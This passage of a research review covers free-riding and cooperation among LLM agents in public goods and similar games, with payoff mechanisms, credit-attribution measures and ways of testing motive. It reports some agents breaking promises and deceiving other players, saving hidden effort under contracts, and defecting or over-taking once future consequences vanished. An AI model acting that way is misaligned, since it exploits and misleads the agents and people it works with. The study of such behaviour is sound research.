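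- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a withholder had to pay 0.4 to each of the others, a lone withholder would end with 1.2, less than the 1.5 it would get by giving.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a design, the group votes, and the agents play under the winning proposal. Contracts also need someone to observe the agents' moves and enforce the payments.

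The other games were the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both players receive the lower one, but the player who named it gains another $2 and the other player loses $2. Each player therefore wants to name a price just below the other's. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

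Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran Gemini both with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in the other games but withheld about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

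The scores below combine all four games. A score of 0 means that the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and a score of 1 means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows scores after the researchers simulated selection by making models that earned more become more common over 1,000 steps. They could not do this for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
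|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Theory alone would not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputation includes the fuller history. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the agents still have to reach the cooperative one.

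#### Why contracts and mediation led

With contracts and mediation, a group may need only one agent to design good terms. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts, once in force, would make giving at least as good as withholding whatever the others did, and sometimes better.

Mediation initially did worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a suitable mediator. GPT-4o averaged 0.243 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. After selection made the weaker models rarer, mediation did as well as contracts.

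Reputation encourages cooperation only if agents benefit from a good record. Here, agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They also defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. An agent could therefore damage its prospects by defecting, but had little to gain from a record of cooperation. Agents other than the Gemini models withheld in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in the public goods game, so many began with a bad record.

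Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can see what has changed and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs, but under a reputation system the agent has to interpret a history and predict what a stranger will do. The lower score with the fuller history fits this suggestion, as does the uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of the agents' explanations under reputation, but the experiment did not test the idea directly. Tewolde also warns that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that its reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour.

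Wealth was unequal under contracts even though scores were high. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. Universal cooperation produces the highest possible total in all four games, and contracts only move points between agents, so one agent can average above 1 only if others average below 1. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts, but this problem usually went away as selection made the occasional defectors less common.

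### Agents that value the group's total

The mechanisms above leave an agent's preferences alone and change its situation. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, do the reverse. Their prosocial agent chooses the action that maximises:

own payoff + λ × (sum of everyone's payoffs)

The agent gives the group's total payoff a weight of λ, which is 0 for a purely selfish agent. In the four-agent example under the equal split, giving a token lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so the agent gives if its λ is above 1. The weight doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that withheld while the others gave would still end 10 tokens ahead of them.

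#### What contracts cannot cover

Huang and colleagues argue that mechanisms alone can't always produce the best result, because a contract can set different terms only for situations it distinguishes. If the best action differs between two situations that the contract treats alike, a single rule will be wrong in at least one. Their theorem is that selfish agents then fall short of the best possible total under any available mechanism.

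However, the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. Its central condition is that, under every available mechanism, there are situations in which none of the best outcomes for the group is an equilibrium among selfish agents. It follows almost immediately that selfish agents fall short in those situations. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often real settings meet this condition. Huang and colleagues accept that a setting doesn't meet it if a contract can cover everything relevant or make unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome.

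Agents with a high enough λ can reach the best outcome, but only if they recognise which action is best in each situation. They therefore need both different preferences and information that the contract lacks.

#### When prosociality pays each agent

A second theorem covers strict social dilemmas, where an agent always earns more by defecting, cooperating always raises the group's total, and every agent prefers all cooperating to all defecting. If all the agents in such a dilemma are prosocial enough to cooperate, each earns more than it would if all were selfish. In the four-agent example, each ends with 16 tokens instead of 10.

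This guarantee depends on the other agents. If one of the four withholds, the givers are still better off than if nobody gave, though the withholder gains most. If only two give, the givers end with 8 each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody gave. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent can exploit the rest and make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents could check one another's code for prosociality before working together.

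#### Tests with hidden effort

To test the theory, the researchers extended the prisoner's dilemma so that each player chose a level of effort as well as whether to cooperate. Contracts could depend on cooperation but not on effort. The experiment used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers told selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's total, and gave a third set neither instruction. The table shows average efficiency across the five models, where 100 per cent is the best result for the group.

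| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract cooperated about 82 per cent of the time but often chose low effort. The contract stopped them from defecting openly but could not be enforced on hidden effort, so they saved effort there. In the ordinary game, without hidden effort, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract was only 16 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

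The prosocial results are close to 100 per cent partly because the prompt instructs agents to pursue the outcome that efficiency measures. The middle row is more informative about how models behave by default. Agents given neither instruction did badly without a contract, but with one they did almost as well as prosocial agents, even if nobody enforced it. For these agents, an agreement closed most of the gap that Huang and colleagues attribute to prosociality. Some of the improvement may have come from talking, because agents without a contract could not communicate.

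Contracts helped less in a version of the GovSim fishing game. Moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the group's total catch by about 120 units and extended the lake's survival by about four months. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 units. When the lake regrew at a fixed rate, enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 units, because agents set their catch limits too low and seldom revised them. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds. An enforced contract can therefore prevent over-harvesting but still leave the group poorer if it sets the limit too low.

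### The case for equal payoffs

Proportional shares, bonuses and contracts can leave some agents richer than others. Equal payoffs avoid this, and there are good reasons to want equality even if some agents withhold.

Equal payoffs insure agents against bad luck. Suppose each of four agents spends 10 tokens on a project that has an even chance of returning 32 tokens and otherwise returns nothing. An agent that keeps its own result has a 50 per cent chance of ending with nothing. If the four split their returns equally, each still averages 16 tokens, but the chance of ending with nothing falls to about 6 per cent, because all four projects would have to fail.

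This insurance needn't cover agents that did nothing. If the program has a record of what each agent spent, it can divide the combined returns in proportion to spending, whatever each project returned. All four agents are then as well insured as before, but one that spends nothing receives nothing. If the program has only the results, it can't distinguish an unlucky agent from an idle one, and the case for an equal split is stronger. The insurance matters much less if an agent's balance is only a number in the final table than if the agent needs its tokens in later rounds or holds them on someone's behalf.

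Equal payoffs also suit agents of unequal ability. Suppose three agents have 10 tokens each, the fourth has 4, and all of them contribute everything. Proportional shares leave the first three with 16 each and the fourth with 6.4, while an equal split leaves all four with 13.6. Under proportional shares, the fourth agent ends with less than an agent that started with 10 tokens and kept them.

A designer could base each agent's share on the fraction of its ability that it used. But that requires knowing what each agent is capable of, and an agent could then raise its share by appearing weak. Equal rewards don't always help weaker agents. In Sunehag and colleagues' football example, training on a common reward makes the weaker player stop shooting. But equal rewards do let a team leave the work to its most able members without making the others poorer, which is an advantage when extra work would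 add nothing.

The third argument, that agents with equal payoffs have no reason to compete, has experimental support. Teams that Jha and colleagues trained on a common reward succeeded far more often than teams trained on individual rewards. In the information-sharing task, where each agent had its own revenue, many o3 agents treated requests for help as a chance to bargain.

However, the individual rewards in both experiments were for an agent's own results, not for helping others. When Yadav and colleagues added a bonus for sharing, o3's output nearly tripled. The evidence therefore counts against rewarding agents separately for results that depend on one another's help, but not against rewarding the help itself. Unequal payoffs don't always make agents competitive. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents almost never gave competitiveness as a reason for their choices, although their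 prompts told them to maximise their own points rather than to finish ahead of others.

A designer can also combine the two rules by dividing part of the pool according to contributions and the rest equally. With the usual four agents, three of which give 10 tokens and one of which gives nothing, the results are:

| Part of the pool divided by contribution | Each giver | The withholder | Each agent, had all four given |
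|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| Half | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| All | 16 | 10 | 16 |

When the program divides half of the pool by contribution, the withholder still ends richer than the givers, but it gains nothing by withholding, because it would also have had 16 by giving. Any larger part makes withholding costly. In general, giving pays when the part divided by contribution is greater than:

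(1 − r/N) / (r − r/N)

With a multiplier of 1.6, this threshold is 50 per cent for four agents and about 62 per cent for a hundred, and it never exceeds 62.5 per cent in a group of any size. The program could therefore divide more than a third of the pool equally without giving any agent a reason to withhold.

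## Measuring free-riding when wealth is equal

Equal balances can hide free-riding, whether the designer chose to split the proceeds equally or the program didn't deduct anything for effort. To detect it, an analyst needs separate records of each agent's contribution, its wealth, and any resources it used that the program doesn't deduct from that wealth, such as tokens, tool calls or time.

### Gain and loss against a default

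With these records, the analyst can compare what happened with what would have happened under a stated default. A natural default is that the agent gives its fair share and the others do exactly what they did. This produces two numbers:

gain to the withholder = its actual payoff − its payoff under the default

loss to each other agent = that agent's payoff under the default − its actual payoff

An agent's payoff here is its recorded wealth minus any unrecorded cost it bears. The withholder exploited the others only if withholding raised its own payoff and lowered theirs. If the others lost but the withholder gained nothing, it harmed them without exploiting them. If it gained and nobody lost, it avoided work that the group didn't need.

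This two-number test combines two standard ideas but doesn't come from a published study. Game theorists compare a player's payoff with what the player would have earned from another move, and economists call the effect of one person's choice on other people's welfare an "externality."

The table applies the test to the earlier four-agent example, in which three agents give 10 units and one gives nothing. The default is that the fourth agent also gives 10 units. *w* is the burden that a unit of labour places on the agent that supplies it.

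| Payoff rule | Gain to the withholder | Loss to each giver | Payoff equality index | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Kept tokens plus an equal share | 6 | 4 | 0.87 | Yes |
| B. Full pooling | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| C. Unrecorded labour | 10*w* − 4 | 4 | 1 | If *w* is above 0.4 |
| D. Fixed prize | 10*w* | 0 | 1 | No |

With a labour cost of 1, the gain and loss under rule C are the same as under rule A, but the index stays at 1 because it is calculated from recorded wealth.

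The answer can change with the default, so an analyst should choose the default before looking at the results. Under rule D, a fair share could also mean an equal split of the 30 units needed. If the others would have cut back to that level too, the idle agent exploited them whenever labour is a burden. That assumption is reasonable if the agents could agree on a division of work beforehand, but not if they chose simultaneously without talking.

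The test can also detect exploitation when balances are nearly equal. In the last round of Borah's shared-harvest game, an agent that takes $30 from a full pool instead of $15 gains $1.25 and costs each of the others $3.75, yet the equality index for the whole game stays at 0.996. Conversely, in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing task, an agent that never sent anything could finish far ahead of the others but gain nothing by withholding, so it would have done great harm without exploiting anyone.

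In repeated games, one agent's contribution can change what the others do later. The analyst can then read only the immediate gain and loss from the recorded moves, and has to replay the rest of the game to find the full effect. Replaying is straightforward when the strategies are computer code, as in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the analyst would have to replay the game many times with and without the contribution and compare the averages.

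### Leave-one-out contribution and the Shapley value

Many teams of LLM agents produce a single answer or report, with no separate payoff for each agent. An analyst can still estimate how much the result depended on each agent by calculating its leave-one-out contribution, which is the group's result with the agent's actual actions minus the result with those actions removed or replaced by a stated default. Malenfant's CREDIT method makes this kind of comparison by replaying an episode with and without a query.

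If the default is a fair share, a withholder's leave-one-out contribution equals its own gain minus the others' combined losses. In the example, this is 6 − 12 = −6 under rule A and −1.5 − 4.5 = −6 under full pooling. The withholder made the group 6 tokens poorer in both cases but profited only under rule A, so leave-one-out contribution can't replace the two-number test.

The leave-one-out measure also fails when contributors are redundant. Suppose all four agents supply 10 units under rule D. The group would still win the prize of 64 if any one of them were removed, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero, even though all four contributed.

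The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this problem. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains it by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. Each agent may improve on what the agents before it could achieve, and its Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

Shapley value of agent i = average over all orders of [v(earlier agents plus i) − v(earlier agents)]

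Here v is what a given set of agents would achieve without the rest. If each of the four agents would supply 10 units, the team wins the prize when the third one joins. Each agent comes third in six of the 24 possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 64/4 = 16.

If only three agents work, the team wins the prize when the last of those three joins. Each worker is the last of the three in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 64/3, or about 21.3. Leave-one-out contribution is now too high. The group would have won nothing without any one of the workers, so each worker's contribution is 64, and the three contributions add up to three times the prize.

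| Who works | Leave-one-out, each worker | Shapley value, each worker | Either measure, idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 16 | – |
| Three of the four | 64 | 21.3 | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to what the whole team achieved, so they suit dividing credit. Leave-one-out contribution is still the right measure of whether the team could do without a particular agent. When all four agents work, it correctly shows that any one of them could have stopped.

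*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams where every agent has an identical clone. Removing an agent changes nothing, because its clone does the same work. A reasonable division would give the two clones equal credit.

Copied work is harder to judge. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) claims that under Shapley values, an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit. That is true only if the agent couldn't have done the work alone. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1. If either of two agents can find it independently, whichever joins first adds the full value, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If one of them can only copy the other, it adds nothing in either order and has a value of 0. To distinguish these cases, an analyst would have to run the suspected copier without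 the other agent, since deleting a reply from the transcript isn't enough.

Shapley values can also reveal work that a count of completed tasks would miss. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) studied teams in which agents propose ways to do a task, a jury of agents scores the proposals, and the program picks an agent to carry one out. When the agents had no shared memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value in every type of task, although the program didn't always choose it most often. It also contributed by judging the other agents' proposals.

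However, Shapley values take far more computing. For a team of ten, leave-one-out contributions require results for 11 teams, the full team and the ten with one agent missing. Exact Shapley values require results for all 1,023 possible teams, although researchers can estimate them from a sample of the orders in which agents could join. Averaging also discards information about how agents work together. As *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out, a single number fully describes an agent's contribution only if that contribution is the same whoever else is present.

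### Tests of motive

An agent can exploit others without intending to, so a positive result on the two-number test does not establish its motive. Experimenters can rule out some explanations by checking what the agent understood and changing its situation.

Researchers can start by asking the agent about the game. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), four models answered questions about the rules, past rounds and current scores. All four could name the highest and lowest possible payoffs, but the Llama model gave the right payoff for a pair of moves only 82 per cent of the time and correctly counted a player's past choices only 68 per cent of the time.

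*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports that five models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. It warns that this shows only that the agents read the rules, not that they can use them, because the questions asked for numbers printed in the prompt. A better question would ask an agent to calculate what it would earn by giving nothing and by giving everything. In the four-agent example, if the others each give 10 tokens, the answers are 22 and 16.

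If an agent understands the payoffs and withholds tokens for its own gain, it should start giving when each token it gives returns more than one token to it. Raising the multiplier in that example from 1.6 to 5 would make that return 1.25 tokens. An agent that understood this and still gave nothing would not be acting to increase its own tokens.

The change has to affect which choice has the higher payoff. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which left defection the better choice each time. The study still reports more defection at the smallest scale, so the size of the numbers seems to affect some models even when the incentive stays the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) adds that models with identical cooperation rates can follow different strategies,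 and that most models' play moved further from textbook strategies as the stakes rose.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices stayed fairly steady when the payoffs within a game changed. When a model behaves like this, neither giving nor withholding is good evidence that it was pursuing a higher payoff.

An agent may also withhold because it expects others to do so. Scripted partners help test this, because the experimenter knows what they will do. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes one scripted player that always defects and another that plays tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. An agent that cooperates with the second but not the first may just be protecting itself. A partner that always gives, like the one Malenfant used, is a stronger test of exploitation, since an agent that withholds from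 it can't be retaliating.

An agent's position in the game can matter too. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) randomised the order in which agents spoke, so that no agent always had the advantage of hearing the others first. A fuller test would have two agents swap positions between runs, exchanging their names, places in the prompt and speaking order. Whether the withholding stays with the position or moves with the model would suggest which of the two causes it.

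A player that contributes a random whole number from 0 to 10 each round provides a baseline for judging how unusual an agent's behaviour is. It gives nothing in about 9 per cent of rounds and has a 61 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. A single zero is therefore weak evidence of free-riding, but ten in a row would almost never happen by chance.

Experimenters should count unreadable answers separately from zeros, even when such answers are rare. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, 3.2 per cent of cases had formatting errors. If errors at that rate were recorded as zeros, agents that always gave everything would appear to free-ride in about one move in 31.

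### Stated reasons, promises and expectations

Agents' writing can offer further clues. Xie and colleagues tested 11 language models and 50 people in 24 games. They scored behaviour by fixed rules and used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the agents' explanations and messages. In their public goods game, five players each receive 10 tokens a round for ten rounds, with a multiplier of 1.6. The fixed rules measure how often an agent free-rides and how its contributions depend on those of the others. Claude identifies beliefs about the other players in the explanations, and promises, appeals to fairness and accusations in the messages.

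One episode shows what these measures can add. Kimi-K2-Thinking played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.1, and both agents knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Kimi's scores run from 0 to 100.

| Rounds | Behaviour | Concern for others in its reasons | Self-interest in its reasons | Strength of commitment in its messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
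| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

Kimi's moves gave no warning of the defection, but its explanations became more self-interested while it was still cooperating. The scores for the tenth round are weaker evidence, because the judge model could see the agent's move and may have rated the explanation as selfish partly because the agent had defected. Knowledge of the defection can't explain the change in rounds 4 to 9. However, this is a single episode that Xie and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they caution against taking stated reasons at face value.

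They also conclude that people's actions, reasons and messages match more closely than the models' do. The public goods scores don't support this for every model. People scored 83 for actions, 80 for reasons and 90 for messages, whereas GPT-5.1's scores of 93, 90 and 88 are closer together. The conclusion fits GPT-5 pro better, because it scored 91 and 93 for actions and reasons but only 77 for messages.

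An agent's promises can be compared with its moves without interpreting its reasons. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents could give up to 20 tokens. In groups that couldn't communicate, Grok agents gave 1.52 tokens on average and Qwen agents gave nothing, so they looked much alike. Once agents could talk, Qwen made 143 explicit promises about its contributions and broke 13.3 per cent of them, or about 19. Grok was deceptive in 0.9 per cent of cases. A low contributor that misleads the others may do more harm than one that is open about giving little, because the others may give more if they believe it will too.

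Muralidharan and colleagues measured expectations instead. Twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. After every round, each agent privately reported how much people typically give and how much they ought to give. These answers could help explain why an agent gives nothing. An agent that expects nobody else to give may be trying to avoid being exploited, while one that expects everyone else to give and says that they should is making an exception of itself.

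The agents' answers were somewhat related to how much they gave. On average, an agent that gave one token less than it said people ought to give raised its next contribution by about 0.21 tokens. GPT-4o-mini showed no detectable effect, so an agent can state a norm without moving towards it. The prompt may explain part of the link in the other models, because it told agents to consider expectations when deciding how much to give.

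Asking the questions also raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model, and the program included each agent's answers in that agent's later prompts. To measure expectations without influencing the game, experimenters could put the questions to a copy of the agent and keep the answers out of the original's prompts, or ask only after the last round. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may react differently.

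### Payoffs as described and as programmed

All these tests assume that the program calculates payoffs as the prompt describes. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports a case where it didn't. The study placed 540 agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, in groups of four for eight periods. The prompt described a shared stock of materials from which each agent could request up to 36 units per period. But the program granted every request in full, even when the stock was too small to cover it, and refilled an empty stock to 30 units. No agent's requests could affect another agent's payoff, so the loss in the two-number test would have been zero whatever an agent did.

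After the game, Downes and colleagues asked each surviving agent how much it would request for each of ten possible average requests by the others. None said it would always request the maximum, as a free-rider would. In an earlier experiment that asked people similar questions about a public goods game, about 30 per cent were free-riders. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their result can't show that LLM agents don't free-ride, because their game offered nothing to free-ride on.

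The agents knew only what the prompt said, though, so their behaviour is still evidence of how they respond to a described commons. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 each period and had to leave the game if the reserve ran out. To survive, an agent had to request at least 13.75 units per period on average. Between 22 and 32 per cent of agents, depending on the model, requested too little and went bankrupt, although larger requests would have harmed nobody.

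In the version where requests had no lasting consequences, by contrast, Claude agents requested 17.7 units more in the final period than their mid-game average. By then they had no future stock to protect. An agent can therefore seem restrained in a questionnaire and still take much more once restraint has no purpose.

Comparison with scripted players also kept the researchers from mistaking the effect of the program's refill rule for successful coordination. The stock in the Claude groups ended at or very near 30 units, but it also ended at 30 when scripted agents always took the maximum or requested random amounts.

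A live platform can have the same problem. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, Lei and Lei (2026) studied AITRAP, where 22 agents earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning. The platform announced a tenfold reward for continuing a chain at a depth of four steps or more. According to their reconstruction of the code, the typical reward was 2.85 times the base amount, and an agent received the bonus only if four conditions held. If an agent continued its own step first, nobody could earn the bonus for continuing that step.

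An agent responding to the actual rewards could therefore look like a free-rider to someone who knew only the announcement. For example, work that cost an agent five times the base reward would be worthwhile at the announced rate but not at the typical one.

Some steps met all four conditions and still earned no bonus, so the reconstruction is incomplete. Lei and Lei list nine possible explanations, including outdated documentation and rewards missing from the public data. The first author created the platform, so their study isn't an independent audit.

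Researchers can catch many such errors before running any language model by having scripted agents make known moves. In the four-agent example, if three agents give 10 tokens each and one gives nothing, the balances should be 12, 12, 12 and 22. If one agent then gives an extra token, each of the others should receive 0.4 more. A similar check in the game by Downes and colleagues would have shown that agents had no effect on one another.

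If the payoffs in the prompt and the program still differ, the two-number test should use the program's, because those determine who gained and lost. An agent's motive, however, depends on the payoffs it believed it faced, and the prompt may be its only source for those.

### Whether games predict teamwork

Even an accurate measure of free-riding in a game may not predict how a model behaves in a working team. Kumar and colleagues tested this with the 41 models from their six games. Teams of agents shared a budget to analyse data, build models and write scientific reports. The researchers ran 17,388 of these simulations and scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

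The table shows how expected scores change when a model's behaviour in a game rises by one standard deviation, controlling for the model's size and its results on other benchmarks.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more to its group in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Makes more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
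| Draws more from the pool to improve its own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Models that gave more in the public goods game tended to write reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete, so generosity in that game is not a simple sign of a good teammate.

Only the last row shows the same direction for all three scores. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that models which withdraw from team production do worse. But this is the game in which a player that draws nothing makes its whole group fail. If all ten players draw the same whole number of units, each must draw at least 6 to win the prize, and anything above 6 is wasted. Drawing more could therefore mean wasting resources or contributing properly, depending on how much a model drew to begin with, so the result doesn't show that free-riders write worse reports.

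The number of simulations also makes the figures look more certain than they are. Each model has one average score per game, so the comparison depends on differences between 41 models. The prediction equation has no separate term for unexplained differences between them, which probably makes the reported margins of error too small. Kumar and colleagues claim only that behaviour in the games helps predict the results, not that it causes them.

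The games are much faster to run, however. All six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single team report. They could help researchers decide which models to study more closely, but researchers would still have to measure what an agent contributes in a working team to find out whether it free-rides there.
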